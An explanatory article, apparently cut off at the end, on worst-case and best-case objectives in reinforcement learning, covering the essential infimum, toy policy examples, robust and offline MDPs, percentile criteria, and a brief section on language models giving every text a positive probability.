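# Worst-case and best-case objectives in reinforcement learning, and how each treats rare low returns

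## Returns, policies and three ways to score a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward, which its designers have set high for outcomes they want and low for outcomes they don't. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Chance usually affects the outcome, so the same way of behaving earns different totals on different attempts. Comparing two ways of behaving therefore requires a rule for turning a spread of totals into one score.

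Designers usually score a policy by its average return. They could instead use the lowest return it can produce, which gives the worst-case objective, or the highest, which gives the best-case objective. These scores can differ greatly, especially for a policy that nearly always does well but very occasionally does terribly.

### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls everything outside the agent the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. Both can be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier, which is what "Markov" means.

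One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. Its two states are high battery and low battery. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. If it searches, with some probability the battery lasts and the robot earns a reward for the cans it finds. Otherwise the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

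A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. "Recharge whenever the battery is low" is a policy, and so is "when the battery is low, search nine times out of ten and otherwise recharge". *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) sets out the most general form, in which the rule may depend on everything that has happened so far and may choose at random.

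Many tasks break up into separate attempts, or episodes: one play of a game, one trip through a maze. The full record of an episode, with every state, action and reward in order, is its trajectory. The return is the total reward along that trajectory:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards in the order they arrive, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, which works for an episode that ends. If the task goes on forever, that sum can grow without limit, but a γ below 1 keeps the return finite as long as the rewards are bounded. For instance, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9.

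"Return" has a second meaning in the literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as the *expected* total, though its formulas then take expectations and minimums of it. For worst cases, the return has to be the total from one particular run, because an expected total is a single number and has no worst case.

### One policy, many returns

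Two runs of the same policy will often give different returns. Munos (2019) traces the randomness to the rewards, to the environment's transitions between states, and to the policy itself, if it picks actions at random. Even if the can-collecting robot follows a fixed rule, its battery will run flat on some days and not on others if the rule ever sends it searching on a low charge. A policy that picks actions at random produces a spread of returns even in an environment with no randomness.

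The return distribution of a policy lists every return the policy can produce, with the probability of each. If returns vary continuously, the distribution is a probability curve instead of a list. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) covers how to compute and learn such distributions. Any single score discards most of the distribution, so it matters which part the score keeps.

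Li and Czarnecki compare two investment plans. The first brings a profit of 10 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 10 with probability 0.1. The second brings a profit of 20 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 20 with probability 0.3. Both have an average of 8, so an agent that maximises the average has no reason to prefer either plan or to avoid any random mixture of the two. But an investor who can't survive a loss of more than 15 has a strong reason to prefer the first.

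### The three scores

Write π for a policy, G for its random return, and P_π for probabilities when the agent follows π. The expected return, or mean, weights every possible return g by its probability and adds up the results:

mean(π) = E_π[G] = Σ g · P_π(G = g)

The expected return is roughly what the agent earns per episode, averaged over many episodes. Most of reinforcement learning assumes the aim is to maximise it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the term "reward hypothesis" for the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward.

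The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest return it can produce with positive probability. The best-case value is the highest. When a policy has only finitely many possible returns, these are an ordinary minimum and maximum:

worst(π) = min { g : P_π(G = g) > 0 }

best(π) = max { g : P_π(G = g) > 0 }

Each score gives an objective, which is to find the policy that maximizes that score. The worst-case objective is to find the policy with the largest minimum return, which decision theorists call "maximin". Engineers usually minimize costs rather than maximize rewards, so they call it "minimax". Coraluppi and Marcus, in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy that minimizes the largest total cost over all trajectories that occur with non-zero probability under that policy. If costs are treated as negative rewards,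 this is the same as the worst-case objective above.

### Infimum, minimum and probability zero

The ordinary minimum is enough for a finite MDP whose episodes have a fixed maximum length. In other cases it can fail, as an example with coin tosses illustrates.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives a reward of 1/n if this happens on toss n. The possible returns are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each has positive probability, but none is the lowest, so there is no minimum. The returns do have an infimum, the greatest number that none of them falls below, which is 0. A minimum is an infimum that some return reaches. Similarly, the supremum is the least number that none of the returns exceeds.

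If the agent instead receives 10 whenever the first heads arrives, it gets 10 with probability one, so 10 is surely the right score. But the plain infimum over every sequence one could write down is 0, because it includes the probability-zero sequence in which heads never arrives and the return is 0. The plain infimum also depends on which probability-zero sequences the problem description includes, so two policies with identical return distributions could get different scores.

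The worst case can't always be defined as the infimum over trajectories with positive probability, because in a task that never ends there may be no such trajectories. Munos gives an example in which the reward at each step is 0 or 1, each with probability one half, and the discount factor is one half. Every infinite sequence of rewards has probability zero, but the returns are spread evenly from 0 to 2, with a mean of 1, and it would be odd to say that this policy has no worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus avoid this difficulty by treating the endless problem as the limit of longer and longer finite ones.

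The general remedy is the essential infimum, which looks at ranges of returns and ignores any range that has probability zero:

worst(π) = ess inf G = sup { x : P_π(G < x) = 0 }

best(π) = ess sup G = inf { x : P_π(G > x) = 0 }

Here "inf" and "sup" are short for infimum and supremum. The worst-case value is the largest number that the return has zero probability of falling below, and the best-case value is the smallest number that it has zero probability of exceeding. For the agent that always ends up with 10, the worst-case value is 10. In Munos's example it is 0, because for any x above 0 there is a positive probability of a return below x. With finitely many possible returns, the definitions reduce to the minimum and maximum given earlier.

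Even this does not help when the rewards carry normally distributed noise. The return then has no lower bound, so every policy has a worst-case value of minus infinity and the criterion ranks them all equally.

### Steady, Rare-loss and Long-shot

Three made-up policies show how much the scores can differ. The task is a very small MDP in which the agent makes one choice and receives one reward, and then the episode ends.

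Steady always returns 10. Rare-loss returns −1000 with probability 0.0001 and 12 otherwise. Long-shot returns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst-case value | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rare-loss | 12 (probability 0.9999) or −1000 (probability 0.0001) | 11.90 | 10.1 | −1000 | 12 |
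| Long-shot | 100 (probability 0.01) or 0 (probability 0.99) | 1 | 9.95 | 0 | 100 |

The mean of Rare-loss is 0.9999 × 12 + 0.0001 × (−1000), which is 11.9988 − 0.1, or about 11.90. The chance of losing 1000 lowers the mean by only about 0.1, so Rare-loss still has a clearly higher mean than Steady. Over ten thousand episodes, an agent that follows Rare-loss can expect to collect about 119,000, including the one loss of 1000 it can expect in that time, compared with 100,000 for Steady.

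An agent that maximises the expected return will therefore choose Rare-loss. One that uses the worst-case objective will choose Steady, whose lowest return is 10, compared with 0 for Long-shot and −1000 for Rare-loss. One that uses the best-case objective will choose Long-shot, even though that policy returns 0 ninety-nine times in a hundred. Each policy ranks first on one score, second on another and last on the third.

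The table includes the standard deviation, which measures how far returns typically stray from their mean, mainly to show how little it helps. It is nearly the same for Rare-loss and Long-shot, even though Rare-loss strays by losing 1000 on rare occasions and Long-shot by winning 100 somewhat more often. Hardly anyone would regard those as the same kind of risk. The standard deviation squares every departure from the mean, so it treats departures above and below the mean alike.

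### Where the worst-case criterion came from

Scoring policies by the mean was already the convention in 1957, when the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote that people more or less unanimously measured a policy's value by "some average of the possible outcomes" (quoted in Bellemare's 2023 lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*). Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* traces the worst-case alternative from eighteenth-century work on errors of measurement, through the game theory of the 1920s, to the statistician Abraham Wald, who made it a general rule for decisions under uncertainty. In Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician does not know which probability distribution produces the data, and picks the decision rule whose largest expected loss across the possible distributions is smallest. Wald therefore took the worst case over distributions but still averaged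 within each one. He thought this reasonable when no prior probabilities are known, though decision theorists have disputed that ever since. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, by Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), had already applied the idea to choices made in stages, where at each stage one can act or pay for more information. Control engineers also adopted it, and Coraluppi and Marcus cite work from 1971 as an early case of minimax control for systems with random behaviour. The idea reached reinforcement learning with Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994). Heger complained that most researchers in the field had ignored alternatives to the expected value, which he thought could be a "treacherous" guide, and he proposed the minimax criterion and an algorithm for learning it.

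Heger also gave an example with two policies, which García and Fernández reproduce. The first policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst-case return of 44 + 2γ. The second has an expected return of 310 + 2γ, and its worst-case return is the same. Choosing by the mean therefore selects the first policy, which returns one point more on average but has a worst-case return 266 points lower.

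## Why one rare low return fixes the worst-case value

In Heger's example, the policy with the better average ranks lower under the worst-case objective because its worst return is 266 points below the other policy's. The ranking would be the same whether that return occurred in one episode in ten or one in ten million. By definition, the worst-case value of any policy doesn't depend on how often its worst return occurs.

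### The proof

The proof starts from the definition of the worst-case value for a policy π with return G:

worst(π) = sup { x : P_π(G < x) = 0 }

The claim is that if a return of m or less has any positive probability, then worst(π) is at most m.

Write p for the probability of a return of m or less, and suppose p is greater than zero. Take any number x greater than m. Every episode that returns m or less also returns less than x, so

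P_π(G < x) ≥ P_π(G ≤ m) = p > 0

So x is not in the set in the definition, which contains only numbers that the return has zero probability of falling below. The same is true of every other number above m, so the set's supremum is at most m. If the return also never falls below m, then m is in the set, and the worst-case value is exactly m.

The proof requires only that p isn't zero, so a probability of one half gives the same bound as one in a billion. García and Fernández include this in their description of the criterion, saying that the agent maximises the return in the worst scenario "even though the case may be highly unlikely".

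Returns above m don't appear in the proof, so increasing them can't raise the worst-case value. Suppose Rare-loss returned a billion instead of 12 whenever it avoided its loss. Its mean would be about 999,900,000, but its worst-case value would still be −1000, so an agent with the worst-case objective would still choose Steady, which returns 10.

The full size of the loss counts toward the worst-case value. If Rare-loss lost 900 instead of 1000, its worst-case value would rise by 100. Its mean would rise by only 0.01, because the mean multiplies the change by the probability of the loss.

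Reversing the inequalities gives the matching result for the best-case value. If a return of M or more has positive probability, the best-case value is at least M, no matter how low or frequent the other returns are.

### Longer episodes

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so over many steps it can become extremely small, but it stays positive as long as each step is possible. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) describes an unmanned helicopter that may not take its planned action because it has a small chance of a sensing or control failure at each moment. Suppose failures are independent and have a one in a thousand chance of happening at each of ten steps. The probability that all ten steps fail is 10⁻³⁰. If ten failures produce the lowest return, that return is the helicopter's worst-case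 value.

Du and colleagues use the name "Worst Path RL" for the problem of maximising the lowest possible return, which they reach as a limiting case of CVaR, an average over the worst fraction of outcomes. The value of taking action a in state s, and following the policy after that, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min V(s′), over all next states s′ that have positive probability

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the lowest total reward the policy can collect from the next state onwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same equation with an average in place of the minimum, so each V(s′) is weighted by its probability. With the minimum, the probabilities only determine which next states are possible.

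Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, apply this to tasks in which engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. That is enough to calculate both extremes, which depend only on which outcomes have non-zero probability, but not enough to calculate a mean. The highest achievable mean must lie between the highest achievable worst-case value and the highest achievable best-case value. Before they have any data on the probabilities, Engelen and colleagues can use these bounds to rule out actions that no optimal policy would take.

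The minimum applies to the return, not to individual rewards, so an action that loses 1000 doesn't lower the worst-case value if the rest of the episode always earns at least 1000 more than it otherwise would. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1000 at the fiftieth step lowers the return by only about 6. The worst-case value therefore doesn't depend on how unlikely a disaster is, but it can depend heavily on how late the disaster comes. A designer who wants late disasters to count at close to full size needs a discount factor very close to 1.

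### The jump at probability zero

Rare-loss has so far lost 1000 with probability 0.0001. If that probability is p instead, its mean is

12(1 − p) − 1000p = 12 − 1012p

| Probability of the loss | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst-case value | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 11.999999 | 0.03 | −1000 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.90 | 10.1 | −1000 | 12 |
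| 1 in 506 | 10 | 44.9 | −1000 | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.88 | 100.7 | −1000 | 12 |
| 1 in 2 | −494 | 506 | −1000 | 12 |
| 1 | −1000 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 |

The mean falls steadily as the loss becomes more likely. The worst-case value drops by 1012 as soon as the loss becomes possible and does not change further. The best-case value remains 12 until the loss is certain.

Rare-loss has a mean return of 12 − 1012p and Steady always returns 10, so the two means are equal when p = 2/1012, or 1 in 506. An agent that maximises the mean prefers Rare-loss whenever the loss is less likely than that. An agent that maximises the worst-case value prefers Steady whenever p is positive, and prefers Rare-loss only when p is zero.

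The jump also appears in the return guaranteed at different levels of confidence. With p at 1 in 10,000, Rare-loss returns at least 12 with 99.99 per cent confidence, but the highest return guaranteed with 100 per cent confidence is −1000. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023) defines a family of scores of this kind, in which the essential infimum is the score at 100 per cent confidence.

The jump makes the worst-case value very sensitive to how people model a task. If an engineer rounds a one-in-a-billion transition down to zero, the mean barely changes, but the worst-case value of Rare-loss rises from −1000 to 12.

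Some pessimistic criteria don't have this jump. In one, an adversary may change the transition probabilities before the agent takes an average, but only up to a limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Making the worst next state certain, when its original probability is p, requires a divergence of ln(1/p). *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that the score falls to the minimum if p is greater than e^(−δ). The adversary needs a divergence of about 9.2 for a loss with probability 1 in 10,000, and about 20.7 for one in a billion. With a limit of 10, Rare-loss would therefore score −1000 at 1 in 10,000, but higher than −1000 at one in a billion.

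### Variance above the floor and below the ceiling

The worst-case criterion penalises variability in a policy's returns only when it lowers the minimum, so García and Fernández are misleading when they introduce it as a way to penalise variability. Consider a policy that returns 11 or 10,000 with equal probability. Its standard deviation is about 4,995, but its worst-case value is 11, so an agent with the worst-case objective prefers it to Steady. An agent that penalises variance might not. If the score is the mean minus the variance, this policy gets about −24.9 million and Steady gets 10, which is absurd because this policy always returns more than Steady. Petrik likewise objects that variance, as a measure of risk, "also penalizes upside".

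A small variance doesn't rule out a very low worst-case value either. When Rare-loss has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1000, its standard deviation is 0.03, but its worst-case value is still −1000. García and Fernández count this among the drawbacks of variance, since a small variance can hide very severe but very unlikely events.

Rare-loss and Long-shot have nearly the same variance, even though Rare-loss has a return far below its mean and Long-shot has one far above. When a policy has only two possible returns, its variance is the distance from the mean to the higher return multiplied by the distance from the mean to the lower one. That is about 0.1 × 1012, or 102, for Rare-loss and 99 × 1, or 99, for Long-shot.

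The worst-case value keeps the rare return of Rare-loss and the usual return of Long-shot, and the best-case value does the opposite. (Both objectives do rank Long-shot above Rare-loss, but only because of the particular numbers.)

So an agent with the worst-case objective accepts any amount of spread above the lowest possible return, while one with the best-case objective accepts any amount below the highest. Best-case objectives therefore offer no protection against low returns, even frequent ones. Suppose Long-shot lost a million every time it failed to win. Its mean would fall from 1 to −989,999, but its best-case value would still be 100. That value would be the same even if the win came once in a billion episodes.

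### When returns have no floor

Normally distributed noise gives every policy a worst-case value of minus infinity. If Steady's return carried such noise with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a return below −1000 would be less than 10^−221,000. The worst-case objective would still rank Steady no higher than a policy that averages −500 with the same noise.

Rare low returns can determine the worst-case value even without unusual noise. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit, and finds it with probability one half at each step. It loses 2 points on average, but it could take any number of steps with positive probability, so without discounting its worst-case value is minus infinity.

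The usual solution is to bound the rewards and discount them, as Engelen and colleagues do. If every reward lies between −R and R, no return can be lower than −R/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 the robot's worst-case value is −10. Du and colleagues instead fix the number of steps in an episode and restrict each reward to between 0 and 1, so no return can be negative.

A bound removes the infinities, but it doesn't necessarily make the criterion informative. If an engineer replaces every return below −1000 with −1000, the policies with unbounded noise are still tied, because they all score −1000 instead of minus infinity.

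### When worst returns are equal

Ties are a problem even in small, finite tasks. Suppose one version of Rare-loss loses 1000 once in a hundred episodes and another loses it once in a million. Their means are 1.88 and 11.999, but both have a worst-case value of −1000. An engineer who made the loss ten thousand times less likely would therefore not improve the worst-case value.

If every available policy has some chance of the same worst disaster, they all have the same worst-case value. An agent that maximises only this value then has no reason to keep the chance of disaster small, even though people use the criterion out of caution.

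A lexicographic rule can break the tie. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under such a rule, the agent compares worst-case values first and looks at the mean only if they are equal:

prefer π to π′ if worst(π) > worst(π′), or if worst(π) = worst(π′) and mean(π) > mean(π′)

Breaking ties by the mean selects the version of Rare-loss with the one-in-a-million loss, but it doesn't always favour the safer policy. Suppose one policy loses 1000 once in a hundred episodes and otherwise returns 1000, for a mean of 980, while another loses 1000 once in a million episodes and otherwise returns 12. Their worst-case values are equal, so the agent picks the first for its higher mean, even though it is ten thousand times more likely to lose 1000.

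If the chance of disaster is what matters, the agent should use it to break ties between two policies with the same lowest return. It prefers the policy that gives that return the smaller probability. If the probabilities are equal, it compares those of the next lowest return, and so on, until it finds a difference. This rule makes the agent avoid the policy that loses 1000 once in a hundred episodes. However, even a tiny reduction in the chance of disaster then outweighs any loss in the mean.

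*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013) describes a related rule. The agent rules out every policy that can produce outcomes below a threshold, "no matter what is their probability", and then maximises the mean among the remaining policies. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014), in *Expectations or Guarantees?*, present the same approach as a way to build controllers that perform well in everyday conditions and meet a strict minimum level of performance in very bad ones.

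The threshold makes a difference because it can be lower than the highest floor any policy can achieve. If we add a policy that returns 9 or 30 with equal probability and set the threshold at 9, both Steady and the new policy pass, and the new policy wins with a mean of 19.5. Steady would win under the lexicographic rule because its floor of 10 is one point higher, regardless of the means.

Neither approach helps in every case. A threshold of 9 rules out every policy if each has some chance of returning −1000. A lexicographic rule always selects a policy, but its choice can depend on a trivial difference in worst-case value. It ranks a policy that returns −999 half the time above one that returns −1000 once in a million, because the tie-break applies only when the worst-case values are equal.

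### Policies that mix

Suppose an agent chooses at random before each episode, following Steady with probability 0.99 and Rare-loss with probability 0.01. Its chance of losing 1000 is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, and its mean return is about 10.02, slightly better than Steady's. Its worst-case value is still −1000 because that loss remains possible.

The mean return of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their means, but its worst-case value is the lower of their worst-case values, however small the weight on the worse policy. Its best-case value is the higher of their best-case values. Engelen and colleagues point out that a random policy has the same worst-case value as if it always chose the worst action it might take, and the same best-case value as if it always chose the best. So under either objective, a mixture never does better than the better of its two policies.

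In game theory, random play can protect a player's average return. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock can lose every game, while someone who picks each move with probability one third gets an average return of zero against any opponent. This guarantee covers only the average over the player's own random choices. The random player can still lose a single game, so the lowest possible return is still a loss.

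Whether to average over the agent's own choices is partly a matter of definition, and it can change the score greatly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) defines the value of a random policy by averaging over its actions and taking the worst outcomes only over the next states. If the loss is a possible next state and we ignore discounting, the mixture of Steady and Rare-loss would score 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1000), or −0.1, in the worst-case limit. It scores −1000 when the worst-case value is defined in terms of actual returns.

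Mixing of this kind is common in training because an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. A standard method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action the agent currently estimates to be best. García and Fernández (2012) warn in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that a helicopter learning to hover this way may crash constantly. Because every action has positive probability in every state, every ε-greedy policy can produce every trajectory that the environment allows. All ε-greedy policies therefore have the same worst-case value, regardless of how well the agent has learned to fly.

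García and Fernández propose starting with a safe controller, adding a little normally distributed noise to its actions, and returning to the original controller whenever the helicopter reaches an unfamiliar state. This should make crashes much rarer. But normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so unless the controller caps it, the literal worst case still includes the effects of enormous deviations.

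### A language model that can write anything

A language model has the same problem on a much larger scale. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has a positive probability at every step. So does every text up to the maximum length, including the worst possible one.

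A language model can be treated as a reinforcement learning policy in which each token is an action and the score of the finished text is the return. If a terrible text is 200 tokens long and each token has a probability of one in a million, the model writes it with probability 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. Nobody will ever see that happen, but the model's worst-case value is still at most the score of that text. Training can make the text less likely, but the worst-case value doesn't change as long as the probability stays above zero, so an untrained model that writes gibberish has the same worst-case value as a carefully trained one.

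Real systems depart from this a little. Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, and many systems choose only among the most likely tokens at each step, so they can never produce some texts. But the cut-off applies to one token at a time, and a harmful text can consist of tokens that are each quite likely where they occur.

A designer can only raise the worst-case value by making the worst texts impossible, for instance with a filter that never misses them. A filter that misses one in a million leaves the worst-case value unchanged. The designer could instead ignore texts below a chosen probability. García and Fernández describe a similar criterion in their survey, which ignores the lowest returns if their probability is below a chosen level. The designer then has to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before it is ignored, a choice that isn't needed with the literal worst-case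 value.

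## What the worst case is taken over: chance, models or inputs

Many methods called "worst-case" tolerate rare low returns because they take the minimum over something other than chance. Heger took the minimum over the chance outcomes of one known process, whereas research on robust MDPs takes it over a set of processes that might be the true one, and research on adversarial attacks takes it over the inputs an opponent might supply.

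Write M for a model, meaning one full specification of the environment's probabilities, 𝓜 for the set of models that might be true, and X for the set of inputs. The three objectives are

over chance: max_π min { g : P_π(G = g) > 0 }

over models: max_π min_{M ∈ 𝓜} E_{π,M}[G]

over inputs: max_π min_{x ∈ X} E_π[G | x]

Of the three objectives, only the worst case over chance is defined as the lowest possible return, however rare that return is. The worst cases over models and over inputs are the lowest expected returns, so once the model or input is fixed, a low return counts in proportion to its probability.

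García and Fernández group worst cases over chance and over models under the heading "worst-case criterion", and separate them by the source of the uncertainty. "Inherent uncertainty" is the randomness of the process, and "parameter uncertainty" is ignorance of its probabilities. Engineers usually face both, so they can easily mistake protection against one for protection against the other.

### Robust MDPs

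Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and a policy that is best for the estimates can do badly under the true probabilities. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) replace the single estimate with a set of possible transition probabilities, and score each policy by its expected return under the least favourable member of that set. Like Wald's rule, this takes the worst case across distributions and an average within each.

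Suppose an engineer knows only that Rare-loss loses 1000 with a probability between 0 and 0.001. Its mean is 12 − 1012p, which is lowest at the top of the interval:

12 − 1012 × 0.001 = 10.99

That is still more than Steady's 10, so the robust agent chooses Rare-loss, even though the policy may lose 1000 once in a thousand episodes. If the interval reaches 0.002, the score is 9.98 and the agent chooses Steady. The robust agent behaves like a mean-maximising agent that assumes the highest loss probability in the set, so it switches when that probability passes 1 in 506, the same threshold as for an agent that maximises the mean.

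More data can change the robust agent's choice. About 1,500 episodes without a loss put p below 0.002 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 3,000 put it below 0.001. A narrower interval for p does not change the minimum over chance unless the engineer can show that p is exactly zero.

For tasks with several steps, Iyengar derives a robust version of the usual equation for the value of a state:

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

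Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state when the agent takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. One can solve the equation by working backwards from the last step. Iyengar describes the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, then an adversary sees the policy and picks the probabilities.

The equation is valid only under a condition Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means the adversary's choice in one place doesn't limit its choices anywhere else. This can make the score too pessimistic. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent receives 1 if the first toss is heads and another 1 if the second is tails. If the same coin is used for both tosses, the expected total is exactly 1 whatever its bias, because any bias that lowers the expected reward from one toss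 raises the other by the same amount. A rectangular adversary may change the bias between tosses, so it sets the probability of heads to 0.4 for the first toss and 0.6 for the second, and the score drops to 0.8.

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui compare an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities once with one that can change them at every step. The first game seems hard to solve, so they solve the second, whose answer is at least as pessimistic. They prove that the gap between the two answers shrinks to zero as the task gets longer, provided that costs are discounted and don't otherwise change over time. For some sets of possible probabilities, the calculation takes hardly longer than for an ordinary MDP.

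In a path-planning example from their 2005 paper, the robust strategy gives a much better worst-case *expected* travel time, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. This guarantee covers the average over many trips, so a traveller who must not be late even once would need a stronger one.

### When chance and models give the same answer

If the set of models allows any probabilities over the possible next states, the adversary gives the worst next state a probability of 1, and the average in Iyengar's equation becomes a minimum. If the reward also doesn't depend on the next state, the result is the equation that Du and colleagues use for the lowest possible return, with the agent choosing the best action. In the running example, p can now be anything from 0 to 1, so Rare-loss scores its worst-case value, 12 − 1012 = −1000.

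This happens whenever the set contains the distribution that makes the worst next state certain, even if it leaves out others. That is why a large enough limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence gave Rare-loss a score of −1000. CVaR equals a worst-case expectation over a particular, smaller set of reweighted probabilities, so it can also be seen as a robust objective.

If an engineer's set includes transitions that can never occur, the robust score can be lower than the true worst-case value. For example, if the set included a transition in which Steady loses 1000, Steady would also score −1000, and the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer it.

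The two scores can also differ for a randomised policy, because Iyengar averages over the agent's random choices. This doesn't affect the best achievable score. Iyengar proves that the agent can do as well without randomising, and the same is true when the score is the minimum over chance.

### Models that fit a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed batch of past data. If the data contain no examples of an action in some state, the agent can't tell from them what that action would do there. Miyaguchi's *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* therefore scores a policy by its lowest expected return over every environment that would have produced the same distribution of data.

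Miyaguchi assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and proves that the worst environment in this very large set matches the true one wherever there are data and gives zero reward forever once the agent leaves the data. A policy that stays within the data therefore keeps its ordinary expected return. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best score grows in proportion to 1/ε², with no assumption about which states and actions the data cover.

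The score is still an average over chance. If a policy goes outside the data in one episode out of 10,000, its score falls by at most one ten-thousandth of the highest possible return. Because the floor is zero, an unfamiliar action can't count as worse than earning nothing. A designer who fears ruin from an unfamiliar action has to include ruin in the reward scale first, and even then the agent will weigh it by its probability.

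In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic, so a sequence of actions has exactly one return in each model and there is no averaging over chance. The sequence's score is its lowest return in any model that fits the data. They also assume known limits on how fast rewards and next states can change as the starting state changes. Without these limits, the data would not constrain rewards or next states between the observed points.

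The exact minimum is hard to compute, so their algorithm maximises a lower bound on it. It joins observed transitions into a sequence, adds up their rewards, and subtracts a penalty for every gap between the end of one transition and the start of the next. The penalty grows with the gap, so the agent tends to stay where data are plentiful. Fonteneau and colleagues test this on a robot that has to reach a high-reward area beyond a puddle, where rewards are highly negative. They find that the algorithm can produce more cautious behaviour than standard methods that extrapolate from nearby data.

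### Sets that are too large

The robust score depends on the set of models, and a common complaint is that this set is too large. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that using a separate interval for each transition probability can describe statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. A confidence region is better founded. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes how to build one from an observed history so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

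Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) argue in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that even these regions are often unnecessarily large. In their example, an action leads to one of three end states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The probabilities are uncertain but average about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, so the expected reward is about 0.19. A standard region with 80 per cent confidence includes a model in which the bad state has a probability of 0.18, so the robust score is only 0.025.

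A score of 0.025 is far more cautious than 80 per cent confidence requires. Under the example's distribution, the probability of the bad state exceeds 0.18 only about 2 per cent of the time, so the score is guaranteed with about 98 per cent confidence. The extra caution arises because the region has to contain the whole list of probabilities, although only one of them affects the reward. Lobo and colleagues show that such regions can also grow considerably with the number of states.

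Lobo and colleagues instead use a percentile directly. Given a probability distribution over models, the agent maximises the expected return that it achieves or exceeds in a fraction 1 − α of them. In the example, with α = 0.2, they report a score of 0.17. An exact calculation gives about 0.15, and both are well above 0.025. Finding the best policy under this criterion is computationally hard in general, so they apply the percentile one step at a time, using sampled models, and maximise a lower bound.

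The percentile criterion tolerates rare low returns because it averages over chance within each model and ignores the worst models. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that Rare-loss has a loss probability of 1 in 10,000 and otherwise thinks it is 1 in 100. The lowest expected return for Rare-loss across the two models is 1.88, so a robust agent chooses Steady. With α = 0.2, the percentile criterion ignores the worse model and scores Rare-loss at 11.90, so the agent chooses Rare-loss. This may be a sensible way to avoid excessive caution about estimates, but it is even further than the robust objective from refusing every rare low return.

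### Infra-Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each model and averages over them. It can perform badly if those probabilities are poor or the true environment isn't among the models. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, lets an agent leave some probabilities unspecified. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

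Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind. It scores a policy by its lower expectation, the smallest value over a set of evaluators:

min over (λ, μ, b) in the set of ( λ E_μ[G] + b )

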